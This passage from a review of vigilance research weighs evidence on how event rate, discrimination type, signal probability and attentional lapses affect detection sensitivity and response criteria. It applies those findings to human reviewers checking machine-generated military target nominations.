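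Their results on change over time were less favorable to the idea. Visual d′ fell over the hour, while auditory d′ did not. Event rate and time each affected visual d′, but Loeb and Binford reported no interaction between them, so it is unclear whether the faster groups lost sensitivity more quickly than the slower ones.

The effect of event rate also depended on how easy the signal was to detect. Metzger, Warm and Senter (1974) showed people pairs of movements of a light bar. In a signal, the second movement was either 8 or 33 percent longer. Participants detected the larger difference more often, and this advantage was twice as large at 21 events a minute as at 6. If the same holds for machine nominations, a faster stream would reduce detection of subtle errors more than of obvious ones.

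A 1969 experiment by Stroh had the opposite result from most others. Participants judged the brightness of lights at 6, 20 or 60 events a minute, and their sensitivity was better at faster rates. Stroh thought this was because they had to compare each light with their memory of an earlier one, and perhaps a shorter gap left less time to forget it. Reece doubted that this could explain the result, but the distinction between tasks that need memory and tasks that don't soon became important.

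In 1970 the psychologists John Swets and Alfred Kristofferson reviewed the evidence on sensitivity (d′) and found more than ten studies in which it did not decline. Much of the contrary evidence came from Mackworth and Taylor, who had found a decline in five studies with the continuous clock. When Jane Mackworth compared that clock with the stepping clock Norman Mackworth had used, d′ fell only on the continuous one. Swets and Kristofferson advised researchers to use weaker signals, with d′ between 1 and 2, and to aim for false-alarm rates above 2 percent so that they could estimate d′ more reliably. They also urged researchers to work out which displays cause a loss of sensitivity.

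Event rate was central to Broadbent's answer. In *Decision and Stress* (1971), he concluded that people should lose sensitivity over time on tasks with a high event rate. He included tasks with brief signals at unexpected moments in this group, which made the continuous clock a high-event-rate task. With brief signals and a low event rate, he expected sensitivity (d′) to hold steady and the criterion to become stricter. If the signal stayed in view until someone noticed it, he expected no decline in detections.

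The last case matters for targeting, since a nomination may stay on the screen for as long as the reviewer wants. But the reviewer can still miss evidence of a mistake that is visible the whole time, and approved nominations are not usually reviewed again.

Jane Mackworth attributed the loss of sensitivity in fast streams to habituation, in which the brain responds less and less to a repeated event. Michael Posner developed the idea in 1975, suggesting that rapid repetition makes the brain less efficient at processing anything that resembles the repeated event, while a slow stream mainly lowers general alertness. The supporting evidence was thin. Posner reproduced a graph on which detection and brain responses both varied with the interval between events, but Klein and Feltmate point out that the detection data came from a visual task and the brain responses from a different experiment with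 sounds. Posner's version did not distinguish the two.

Swets reviewed the field again in 1977, after about 30 more applications of signal detection theory to vigilance, around half of them in industry. He judged that a loss of sensitivity "cannot be taken for granted" and was not very likely on typical displays. Observers did consistently adopt a stricter criterion over time, which often explained the whole fall in detections and almost always explained part of it. When a study found a statistically significant drop in sensitivity (d′), it was around 20 percent.

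For the early-shift reviewer in the worked example, who had a d′ of 2.12, a 20 percent loss would leave a d′ of about 1.7. If c stayed the same, the reviewer would approve 2 or 3 of the 10 invalid nominations instead of 2, and reject about 13 of the 90 valid ones instead of 9. The loss is real but much smaller than in the example's right-hand column, where d′ fell by half. A 20 percent loss may also be high for a typical task, because Swets's figure describes only the studies in which the drop was large enough to be significant.

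### Successive and simultaneous discrimination

Event rate alone could not explain which studies found a decline in sensitivity (d′). In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun had shown people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. This was a fast task, at 30 events a minute. Hits and false alarms both tended to decline with time, but d′ did not.

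Raja Parasuraman identified a second factor in *Task classification and decision processes in monitoring behaviour* (1976), a doctoral thesis with eight experiments. Parasuraman concluded that in most monitoring situations sensitivity holds steady while the criterion becomes stricter. The exceptions were tasks that combined a fast stream of events with a need to notice that an event differed from the ones before it. Parasuraman and the thesis supervisor, D. Roy Davies, presented this scheme at a NATO symposium in 1976 and published it in 1977.

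Their taxonomy sorts vigilance tasks by four features: the type of discrimination, the event rate, the sense involved (sight or hearing), and whether the observer monitors one source or several. Only the type of discrimination and the event rate mattered for sensitivity.

In successive discrimination, the observer must compare each event with a standard held in memory. Detecting a slightly brighter flash is an example, because the flash itself does not show how bright a normal one is. In simultaneous discrimination, the event contains everything the observer needs. In the row of disks, for example, the observer can compare the larger disk with the five ordinary ones.

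Parasuraman and Davies set the boundary between low and high event rates at 24 events a minute, or one every 2.5 seconds. They found losses of sensitivity only in successive tasks at or above that rate, and even there a loss was not certain. The boundary is a way of sorting past studies and does not establish that 23 events a minute is safe or that 25 is dangerous.

The table applies their definitions to the main experiments described so far.

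| Experiment | Signal | Discrimination | Events per minute | Did d′ fall over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth and Taylor, 1963 | Pause in a moving clock hand | Successive | Continuous | Yes |
| Broadbent and Gregory, 1965 | Brighter flash | Successive | 17 | No |
| Loeb and Binford, listening | Louder noise | Successive | 6 to 24 | No |
| Loeb and Binford, visual | Double jump of a light | Successive | 6 to 24 | Yes |
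| Baddeley and Colquhoun, 1969 | Larger disk in a row of six | Simultaneous | 30 | No |

The scheme fits the 1960s dispute fairly well if the continuous clock counts as fast. It fits Loeb and Binford's visual task less well, because most groups in that task saw fewer than 24 events a minute, and Loeb and Binford did not report that the decline was limited to the fastest groups.

Reviewing nominations could be either a simultaneous or a successive task. If a reviewer has an old photograph of a building beside a new one, the task is simultaneous because the two can be compared directly. If the reviewer has to remember how long a hostile tank's gun barrel should be, the task is more like a successive one. But the resemblance to successive tasks is loose, because a vehicle type learned in training may be easier to remember than the exact loudness of the last few tones.

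### Parasuraman's 1979 experiments

The taxonomy came largely from comparing studies that differed in many ways at once. In 1979 Parasuraman published two experiments that deliberately varied the important features. Klein and Feltmate describe both.

The first used sounds at 15 or 30 a minute, with the same signal probability at both rates. In the successive task, every event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one. In the simultaneous task, every event was a short burst of noise and the signal was a burst with a tone inside it. Each of four groups did one combination of task and rate, in three 15-minute blocks after some practice. Participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale after every sound, so Parasuraman could estimate d′ from several levels of caution instead of a single yes-or-no cut-off.

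Sensitivity fell in the group that did the successive task at 30 events a minute, but not in the group that did it at 15 a minute or in either of the simultaneous groups. Unlike Jerison and Pickett's result, this one can't be explained by rarer signals, and it concerns the loss of sensitivity over time as well as the overall level.

But the two tasks differed in more than memory. The simultaneous one required people to pick a tone out of noise, and perhaps that sort of listening doesn't deteriorate. Parasuraman's second experiment addressed this with three visual tasks, all using a pair of lights that flashed together at the same fast rate. In the successive task, the signal was a slight dimming of both lights. In the first simultaneous task, only one light dimmed, so observers could compare it with the other. In the second, a small circle appeared in the center of one light. Detections declined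 in all three tasks, but d′ declined only in the successive task, where observers had to remember how bright the lights normally were.

The comparison between one dimmed light and two is especially well controlled, because the equipment and the kind of change were the same. But the second experiment had no slow condition, so only the first provides evidence that pace matters. That experiment tested only two rates over 45 minutes, and both were several times faster than the paces reported for Lavender and Maven.

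In the thesis, Parasuraman had attributed the loss of sensitivity to limits on memory. Presumably a fast stream gives the observer less time to refresh the standard before the next event arrives. Stroh's result seems to conflict with this, since a faster stream improved sensitivity on a task that also relied on memory. Both findings could hold if a short gap makes each comparison easier while an unbroken run of comparisons tires people, but neither experiment tested that explanation. In 1979, losses of sensitivity had seemed confined to fast successive tasks, but a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found them in a much wider range of tasks.

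The change in criterion was more general, appearing in all four groups of the first experiment. Hits and false alarms both declined over the 45 minutes, almost certainly because people wanted more evidence before reporting a signal. A reviewer who changed in the same way would approve more nominations as the shift went on, whether the stream was slower or faster.

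## Does a faster stream make sensitivity fall faster?

A faster stream usually makes people worse at detecting signals, but it is much less certain whether it also makes them deteriorate more quickly. The main evidence that it does comes from Judi See and colleagues' 1995 meta-analysis of many earlier experiments. Later experiments that compared two rates directly have mostly found worse performance at the faster rate, but not a steeper decline.

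### The 1995 meta-analysis

See and colleagues gathered 42 studies published in English between 1980 and 1992, all of which tested adults and reported a measure of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate reprint the main results. The studies contained 138 conditions, meaning separate combinations of task and circumstances. Where they could, See and colleagues calculated an effect size for each condition:

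effect size = (sensitivity in the first period − sensitivity in the last period) ÷ √(mean square error for time)

The denominator measures how much people's sensitivity varies from one period to the next, after removing the average trend and the stable differences between people. The mean effect size was 0.71, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions.

An effect size is a ratio, so the size of the fall in d′ depends on the denominator. With an effect size of 0.71, d′ fell by about 0.28 if the denominator is 0.4, and by about 0.57 if it is 0.8. So we can't use the meta-analysis to work out how many more invalid nominations a reviewer would approve by the end of a shift.

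The formula may also exaggerate the effect of event rate on the decline. A fast stream contains more events per period, which makes the measurement of each person's d′ more precise. This tends to shrink the formula's denominator, so the effect size can be larger at the fast rate even if d′ falls by the same amount at both rates.

See and colleagues also considered the kind of stimulus people had to judge, in addition to rate and whether the task was simultaneous or successive. In sensory tasks, the signal is a physical change, such as a brighter light or a louder tone. Cognitive tasks, labelled "symbolic" in the table, use letters, digits or other symbols. In one of these, every stimulus was a blurry digit and the signal was a zero. The table shows the mean effect size in each cell, with the number of conditions in brackets.

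| Discrimination | Stimulus | Slow stream | Fast stream | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive | Sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) | +0.34 |
| Successive | Symbolic | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) | −0.02 |
| Simultaneous | Sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) | −0.17 |
| Simultaneous | Symbolic | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) | +0.47 |

The cells contain 136 conditions instead of 138, and their weighted mean is 0.64 instead of 0.71. Two missing conditions could not plausibly explain the difference in means, so See and colleagues may have calculated the overall mean another way.

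The table fits poorly with the earlier taxonomy, which predicts that sensitivity will fall only in fast successive tasks. The largest loss is in slow simultaneous tasks with sensory stimuli. Averaged over all their conditions, successive and simultaneous tasks have nearly equal effect sizes (0.65 and 0.63). See and colleagues concluded that people really do lose sensitivity in "a multitude of other situations as well". The next section discusses doubts about whether measured d′ can support that conclusion.

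The overall difference between rates is also modest, averaging 0.55 for slow streams and 0.66 for fast ones. But these averages combine tasks in which rate seems to matter a good deal with tasks in which it seems not to.

### The three-way interaction

If a faster stream steepened the decline only in successive tasks, there would be an interaction between rate, time and type of discrimination. See and colleagues could treat this as a two-way interaction between rate and type of discrimination, because their effect size already measured change over time. They found a more complicated interaction, in which the effect of rate on the decline depended on the type of discrimination, and this dependence reversed when the stimuli were symbols.

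With sensory stimuli, a faster stream is associated with a steeper decline in sensitivity in successive tasks but not in simultaneous ones, much as the taxonomy would suggest. With symbols, the steeper decline appears only in simultaneous tasks.

See and colleagues tested this with a regression that used each condition's event rate. For successive sensory tasks, the predicted effect size of the decline in sensitivity rose from near zero at the slowest rate to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous symbolic tasks, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. In the other two kinds of task, the predicted decline became slightly smaller as the rate increased.

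There is no obvious reason why symbols should reverse the pattern. The evidence is also uneven, since only 26 of the 136 conditions used slow streams, and only one of those used a simultaneous task with symbols. And because the regression compares different studies, the apparent effect of rate may be due to other differences between them, such as fainter signals or longer sessions in the studies with slow streams.

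### Where does target review fit?

Checks on a nomination involve different types of task. Judging the length of a gun barrel is a sensory task, which is successive if the reviewer relies on memory and simultaneous if a reference picture is on the screen. Comparing a nomination's coordinates with a displayed list of protected sites is a simultaneous task that uses symbols.

Deciding whether a building is still a barracks is harder to classify. The reviewer has to interpret the image and compare it with what they remember about how barracks look and what the rules allow. The successive symbolic cell is probably the closest match, though a task with blurry digits is a poor substitute for judging whether a barracks has become a school.

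This is also the cell with the least evidence, with three slow conditions and five fast ones. The average effect sizes of the two groups are almost identical, which suggests that the reviewer would lose sensitivity over time, but no faster in a fast stream. However, if one slow condition had shown no loss instead of an average one, the slow mean would have been 0.52 and the faster stream would have looked clearly worse. The eight conditions may also come from fewer than eight studies.

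If the reviewer's work is closer to the successive sensory tasks, there is better evidence that a faster stream makes sensitivity fall faster. But that evidence compares slow and fast laboratory streams. The Maven officer reported speeding up from one very slow stream to another, and the meta-analysis offers little guidance about that change.

### Experiments that compared two rates

A more direct approach is to give people the same task at different rates and see whether their performance diverges over the session.

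One experiment of this kind resembles target review because participants had to catch things that an automated system missed. Sixty licensed drivers sat in a simulator while a partially automated car drove itself through fog for 40 minutes. Other cars waited at intersections, and a few stuck out about 38 centimeters into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect these dangerous cars, so drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second. Half the drivers saw 15 cars a minute and half saw 30, and about 5 percent of the cars were dangerous in both groups.

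The faster stream lowered performance throughout. Drivers who saw 30 cars a minute detected fewer of the dangerous ones, had lower sensitivity, and wanted more evidence before reporting a danger. Sensitivity fell over the drive, but the fall was not significantly steeper at the faster rate.

The decline may have been steeper with a faster stream. Detections fell by 20 percent in the group with a fast stream and unpredictable car positions, and by 6 percent in the group with a slow stream and predictable positions. But the difference could be due to chance, since each group had only 15 drivers, or to the uncertainty about where the next car would appear.

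The result was similar for touch. In *Effects of task demands on tactile vigilance* (DeLucia and Greenlee, 2023), participants spent 40 minutes distinguishing between bursts of vibration of different durations. Sensitivity was higher at the slower rate, and detections fell over time at both rates. Again, rate and time did not interact. Participants did not find the faster stream more stressful or demanding, so asking reviewers how hard they are working may not reveal that the pace is harming their performance.

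Claypoole and colleagues (2019) gave 84 participants a cognitive task instead of a sensory one, at either 24 or 40 events a minute. The slower group detected more signals and made fewer false alarms, so they were better at telling signals from non-signals, not just more willing to report them. Performance declined over the session by about as much as it does in sensory tasks. This is good evidence that event rate affects the level of performance in cognitive tasks too, but it does not establish that event rate affects how fast performance declines.

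In a simulation of drone control, a faster stream did not worsen performance. Neubauer, Dillard and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Event Rate on Cerebral Blood Flow Velocity During Vigilance Performance*, asked 20 people to watch the flight paths of pairs of remotely piloted aircraft. Each display lasted 80 milliseconds, and the signal was a pair on course to collide. One group saw 5 displays a minute and the other saw 30. Detections fell over 40 minutes, but the two groups did equally well and declined at about the same rate. Blood flowed faster in the brains of the group that saw 30 displays a minute, which may mean that they were working harder to achieve the same result.

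The two groups also made similar numbers of false alarms, which makes the result more surprising. In each ten-minute period, both groups saw 10 signals, but the slow group had 40 chances to make a false alarm and the fast group had 290. If each group made 4 false alarms, their false-alarm rates would be 10 percent and 1.4 percent. With equal hit rates, d′ would then be about 0.9 higher in the fast group. Neubauer and colleagues did not report d′, so this is only an illustration, but nothing in their data suggests that the faster stream reduced sensitivity.

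Their introduction had repeated the standard view that the decrement tends to be larger in fast streams. That claim is common in the vigilance literature, but experiments that show it are harder to find.

### A cyber-defense task

Another military experiment varied both the pace and the share of events that were signals. In *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), 24 people watched columns of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. New entries appeared at the top and pushed the older ones down. The signal was a new entry that exactly matched one already in its column. The older entries stayed visible, so this was a simultaneous task with symbols. That is one of the two kinds of task in which See and colleagues' regression predicts that a faster stream will make sensitivity fall faster.

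The display changed 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5 or 20 percent of changes contained a signal. Six people took part in each combination. The table gives the percentage of signals they detected.

| Changes per minute | Share that were signals | First 10 minutes | Last 10 minutes | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 87.5 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| 16 | 5% | 60.4 | 43.8 | 55.7 |
| 8 | 20% | 95.8 | 80.2 | 89.1 |
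| 16 | 20% | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.2 |

The faster groups did worse from the first ten minutes onwards, but Sawyer and colleagues found no significant interaction between rate and time. If anything, detections fell more in the slow groups, by an average of 14 percentage points between the first and last periods, compared with 8 in the fast groups.

These numbers are rough because some participants had very few signals to detect. In the slow condition with 5 percent signals, each ten-minute period had only four, so missing one lowered a person's score by 25 points. False alarms were below 1 percent overall, and Sawyer and colleagues did not analyze them. The experiment therefore shows that detections fell, but not how much of the fall was due to lower sensitivity.

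Both rates would count as slow by the usual threshold of 24 events a minute. Sawyer and colleagues chose 16 for the fast condition because people in pilot tests could not do the task effectively at 24 or more. This supports the earlier suspicion that "fast" depends on how much there is to inspect.

### Could these experiments have missed a steeper decline?

These studies could easily have missed a small rate-by-time interaction, because finding one means comparing two declines, each of which is an uncertain difference between early and late performance.

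Suppose a study measures how much each person's sensitivity changes from the first period to the last, then compares those changes between event rates. With 30 people at each rate, as in the driving experiment, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the changes. With 10 or 12 people at each rate, as in the drone and cyber-defense experiments, the difference would have to be more than one standard deviation for the same chance of detection.

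The average difference for successive sensory tasks in the meta-analysis, 0.34, is much smaller. On ordinary assumptions about the errors, it equals about a quarter of a standard deviation, and an experiment would need around 270 people at each rate to have the same chance of detecting it. So the lack of an interaction in these experiments is weak evidence against a modest one. It is stronger evidence against a large one, especially as the decline wasn't consistently steeper in the fast stream.

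There is good evidence that b in the earlier equation, the overall loss of sensitivity at a higher rate, is often greater than zero. The evidence that k, the extra loss over time, is too comes mainly from Parasuraman's 1979 experiment and the comparison across studies in the meta-analysis. A commander therefore has more reason to limit each reviewer's pace than to shorten turns specifically in fast cells.

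### Practice

Most of these experiments tested people new to the task, unlike professional reviewers. In an unusually long study, 36 people did a 30-minute vigilance task in 20 separate sessions, at both 15 and 40 events a minute. They included people in their twenties, middle age and seventies.

With practice, hit rates rose and false-alarm rates fell until they almost stopped improving. The difference in hit rate between the slow and fast streams also shrank, and among the young adults it disappeared. The decline over each session shrank but did not go away.

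Twenty half-hour sessions are only ten hours of practice, which a reviewer might get in the first two days of work. This suggests that single-session experiments exaggerate how much a faster pace would lower an experienced reviewer's detection rate. But the participants repeated one fixed task, while the errors in machine nominations may change with the terrain, the enemy's equipment or a software update, so practice at spotting one kind of error might not help much with another.

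### More signals do not speed the decline

A higher rate of signals does not appear to hasten the decline, and may even slow it, although people sometimes assume the opposite because the observer has more to do. Early studies found a smaller decrement when signals were frequent. Loeb and Binford also cited a 1964 study by Colquhoun and Baddeley in which signal frequency mainly affected the average level of detection, and the results depended heavily on how many signals people had learned to expect during training.

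Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, varied the number of signals while keeping the number of events constant. Five groups watched for 40 minutes as a row of six disks appeared every two seconds. A row with a larger disk was a signal, and these made up 2, 6, 18, 24 or 36 percent of rows, depending on the group. Signal rates therefore ranged from about one every 100 seconds to almost 11 a minute.

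When signals were more common, people detected a larger percentage of them but also made more false alarms. Baddeley and Colquhoun concluded that signal probability had changed the criterion instead of d′. People were more willing to report a larger disk when they expected one. On this task, d′ held steady over the session while the criterion became somewhat stricter, and Klein and Feltmate point out that the criterion changed more when signals were rare.

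More recent evidence suggests that signal probability can also affect sensitivity. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of gray images and responded when one stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Each person did the task with 10, 15 and 20 percent signals. Sensitivity was higher when signals were more common, but these modest changes in probability did not remove its decline over time. Baddeley and Colquhoun used a much wider range of probabilities, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

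The benefit of common signals may be greatest when the stream is fast. In the cyber-defense task, raising the share of signals from 5 to 20 percent made almost no difference to detections at 8 changes a minute, but raised them from 56 to 77 percent at 16 a minute. This interaction narrowly missed statistical significance, but Krulewitz (1977), in *The event rate context in vigilance*, reported a similar pattern. Participants saw 6 or 30 events a minute, and for the first 20 minutes either 2.5 or 12.5 percent were signals. For the next 40 minutes, some stayed at the same percentage and others switched to the other. In the fast stream, those who had started with more signals went on to detect more, while in the slow stream the starting percentage made a negligible difference.

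If the same is true of target review, what reviewers see in training could influence how they begin a real shift. A training set full of obvious mistakes would teach them to expect many invalid nominations. If the real stream contained few, they would probably become more reluctant to reject anything. An observer who looked only at their detections might mistake this adjustment for fatigue.

### If nominations double

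Suppose nominations double and the share of invalid ones stays the same. Signal probability is unchanged, so the reviewer has no new reason to become more or less willing to reject a nomination. Twice as many invalid nominations arrive per minute, but there is no good evidence that this increase in signals would make sensitivity fall faster. The danger comes from the faster pace and from having twice as many invalid nominations to miss.

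The cyber-defense results show how these two problems can combine. At 8 events a minute with 5 percent signals, people detecting signals at the average rate for that condition would miss about 3 of 24 an hour. At 16 events a minute, they would miss about 21 of 48. If the faster pace had not affected detection, they would have missed only between 5 and 6. With 20 percent signals, doubling the event rate would raise misses from about 10 an hour to about 44, compared with 21 from the extra volume alone.

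Splitting the faster stream between two people would prevent most of the additional misses if each performed as well as someone in the slow condition. Sawyer and colleagues make a similar point about cyber-defense, where managers can lower each person's event rate by adding staff.

It would be wrong to apply these multipliers to a real targeting cell. The participants were mostly new to the task and had 3 seconds to respond to each signal. The known review rates from Gaza and Maven are also much lower than 8 a minute. If pace makes no difference at those rates, doubling the nominations would double the number of invalid ones a reviewer approves.

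The result would be different if the extra nominations were not a representative sample. Sawyer and colleagues warn that an attacker could flood a network with harmless traffic that the software is bound to flag. This "prevalence denial attack" would speed up the stream and make real attacks rarer among the flagged items. Decoy tanks would also speed up a targeting reviewer's stream, but they would make signals more common, because a decoy that the software nominates is an invalid nomination. A flood of valid but unimportant targets would be a closer equivalent, because it would speed up the stream and make invalid nominations rarer.

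## Is the loss one of sensitivity, of willingness to respond or of attention?

Most of the evidence that people lose sensitivity during a watch comes from falls in measured d′. But measured d′ can fall even when an observer discriminates as well as before, either because false alarms are too rare to measure or because the observer sometimes stops paying attention. Since 2016, researchers have argued about how much of the vigilance decrement is a real loss of sensitivity.

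### When there are too few false alarms

Thomson, Besner and Smilek began the dispute with *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (2016). They noted that a stricter criterion should lower hits and false alarms together. In many recent tasks, which are short or easy, people make almost no false alarms from the start. Because the false-alarm rate has no room to fall (a floor effect), a stricter criterion lowers only the hit rate and looks like a loss of sensitivity.

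Suppose an observer has a true d′ of 4 throughout an easy task but becomes more reluctant to report signals, so c rises from 1.0 to 1.6. The observer sees 200 non-signals early in the session and 200 late. The most likely number of false alarms is zero in each period, so the researcher applies the usual correction, adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the 200. The estimated false-alarm rate is then about 0.0025 in both periods.

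| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| True d′ | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| True c | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Hit rate | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| False alarms expected in 200 non-signals | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| False-alarm rate after correction | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Measured d′ | 3.81 | 3.21 |
| Measured c | 0.90 | 1.20 |

Measured d′ falls by 0.6 although the observer has lost no sensitivity, and measured c rises by only half as much as it should.

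This problem would affect any attempt to measure the sensitivity of a reviewer who almost never rejects a valid nomination. The early-shift reviewer in the first worked example would not have it, because they would wrongly reject about 20 of every 200 valid nominations.

Some researchers use a different measure, A′, which supposedly doesn't require the impressions to follow normal curves. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, regardless of the true sensitivity. A measure using the correction above did much better, but the example shows that the correction can still mislead when a task is very easy.

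These problems weaken the 1995 meta-analysis, which combined studies that used such measures. They could also exaggerate the effect of event rate. In many experiments, signals are a smaller share of events in the fast stream, which may make observers more reluctant to report them. If false alarms are already near zero, this larger shift in criterion will look like a larger loss of sensitivity.

Some of the older evidence is less vulnerable to a floor effect in false alarms. In Jane Mackworth's 1965 clock experiment, the false-alarm rate could have fallen somewhat but did not. In Parasuraman's 1979 experiment with sounds, false alarms declined in every group, so they can't have started at the floor, yet d′ fell only in the fast successive task.

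### The lure experiment

To test their argument, Thomson and colleagues needed a task that produced more false alarms. Participants saw one word at a time and responded when it named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the second group, the researchers replaced some of those words with lures, which named animals that don't have four legs. Lures were as common as targets.

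When Thomson and colleagues counted responses to all the words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity, and both adopted a stricter criterion. When they counted only responses to the targets and lures in the second group, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer declined. They concluded that the apparent losses of sensitivity in many standard tasks may be shifts in the criterion.

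In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) objected that this task has three kinds of item instead of two. An observer might use one cut-off to separate objects from lures and another to separate lures from targets, and each of the three pairs has its own sensitivity to measure. Leaving the objects out of the calculation doesn't remove them from the task. They also argued that judging so many neutral words should use up the mental resources people need to tell targets from lures. But this seems to support the opposing view, because it implies that sensitivity to the difference between targets and lures should have fallen, and it did not.

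They also argued that very low false-alarm rates distort measures of the criterion as well as measures of sensitivity, and so give no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. The worked example confirms that both measures are distorted. But both distortions favor the sensitivity explanation, because the measures show a loss of sensitivity that did not happen and understate the shift in criterion that did. A fall in d′ when false-alarm rates are close to zero is therefore still poor evidence that sensitivity has fallen.

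Their practical objection was that participants did the 12-minute task online, with no control over where they were or who was with them. All five critics later tested this. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online?*, gave the word task to 130 people in a laboratory and replicated the original results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures. The online setting therefore probably didn't cause the original results, although the objection about three kinds of item still stands.

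The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Fraulini and colleagues accepted that the criterion shifts and that this may contribute to the decrement, but thought it was too early to reject a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues limited the claim in their title to "modern" tasks. Klein and Feltmate agree that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artifact, but think it is unjustified to reject sensitivity loss in every vigilance task. Their view seems right, given Parasuraman's results.

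### Lapses

Jerison and Pickett suspected that an observer may sometimes not look at all. A higher false-alarm rate does not solve this problem, because an observer who is daydreaming will report neither signals nor non-signals.

Suppose the early-shift reviewer, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, begins to approve a quarter of nominations by default, without examining them. The reviewer judges the rest as well as before. The hit rate falls to 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075. By the usual formulas, d′ drops from 2.12 to 1.69 and c rises from 0.22 to 0.59.

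The reviewer seems to have become less sensitive and more reluctant to reject, but neither is true of the nominations they looked at. The apparent loss of sensitivity is 20 percent, about the size that Swets reported in 1977 for studies with a significant decline. This doesn't prove that lapses caused those declines, but ignoring one item in four would be enough to produce a loss of that size.

Lapses might explain Parasuraman's result, if people lapsed more often in the fast successive task than in the other three. His confidence ratings gave a better estimate of d′ than a single yes-or-no answer would have, but he could not tell from them which sounds a listener had ignored.

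### How psychometric curves separate the three

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are too few measurements to determine an observer's sensitivity, criterion, lapse rate and way of responding during a lapse. One solution is to vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength. This plot, called a psychometric curve, is usually S-shaped.

For a reviewer, the strength might be the difference between the gun barrel in the photograph and the barrel of a real hostile tank. The reviewer would rarely reject a target over a tiny difference but would nearly always reject one over a huge difference. If the criterion becomes stricter, the whole curve moves sideways, because the reviewer now needs a larger difference to reject a target. If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes less steep. If the reviewer starts to lapse and approves by default, the top of the curve drops,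 because a reviewer who isn't looking misses even huge differences.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, express this as an equation. With different letters, it is:

P(report) = (1 − L) × Φ((x − t) ÷ n) + L × g

Here x is the strength of the signal, t is the observer's cut-off, and n is the amount of random error in the observer's judgment, so a larger n means lower sensitivity. L is the lapse rate, and g is the chance that the observer reports a signal during a lapse. Φ is the inverse of z and turns a distance into a proportion. If L is 0.25 and g is zero, the observer will report no more than 75 percent of signals, however obvious they are.

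McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 to compare the performance of 99 young adults in the first and last parts of a visual task. They found evidence that the criterion became stricter, sensitivity fell, and lapses became more frequent. The stricter criterion accounted for most of the drop in detections.

The loss of sensitivity has been the hardest of the three to reproduce. In an online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021) asked 129 people to judge whether the gap between two marks exceeded a standard. Between the first four minutes and the last four, they found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion, and only "anecdotal" evidence of lower sensitivity. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance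 Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, reached a similar conclusion. McCarley and Yamani worked on the original study and both replications, so the results are not fully independent.

In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a different group, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), ran a larger test. They reanalyzed data from 553 people who had watched for an arrow slightly out of line with its neighbors. The original analysis had found a highly significant fall in A′. When they fitted psychometric curves to the data, they found evidence for lapses instead of lower sensitivity. This is probably the best single reason to doubt that a fall in A′ or d′ means people have become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

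### A fast task with no loss of sensitivity

Reviewers often have to weigh several pieces of evidence rather than look for a faint physical difference. Gyles and colleagues studied a simple numerical version of this task, using data from 180 people who imagined they were guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, and participants had to decide whether the set came from normal or malicious activity. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, but both varied so much that someone who used only one number could reach a d′ of at most 1. Averaging all four perfectly would raise that limit to 2.

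The session lasted 12 minutes, with 40 events a minute, and 20 percent of them were signals. The estimated lapse rate rose from about 5 to 7 percent, but judgments became slightly more accurate on the items people attended to. The cut-off did not change. These effects were small and partly canceled each other out, so hits and false alarms hardly changed.

The stable cut-off may be the most useful result for target review. Gyles and colleagues suggest that people kept it steady because the instructions told them that normal readings were usually below 500 and malicious ones above it. They could remember that number more easily than a shade of gray or the length of a line. By the same reasoning, a reviewer with a written rule for rejecting nominations might keep a steadier cut-off than one who relies on a feeling that something looks wrong, though few doubts about a target are as easy to put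 into numbers.

The model's account of lapses is harder to believe. It estimated that people reported a signal on 70 percent of lapses early on and 56 percent later, but someone who wasn't paying attention would be unlikely to press a key that often. Some of these "lapses" may be careless or hurried responses.

### When every item needs an answer

In most vigilance tasks, people respond only when they detect a signal, so no response could mean either that they saw no signal or that they weren't looking. But a reviewer has to approve or reject every nomination. The task in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) also required a response to every item. People watched a continuous stream of images and labeled each one short or long. Ninety percent of the images lasted 1.64 seconds and the rest 2.04 seconds, so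 about 36 appeared each minute if there were no gaps between them.

People reported fewer long images over time, both correctly and incorrectly. With each block of about five minutes, the response criterion (c) rose by 0.07, while sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.02, which was not statistically significant. People also left more images unanswered as the session went on, but Skinner and colleagues found that this was not the main cause of the shift in criterion.

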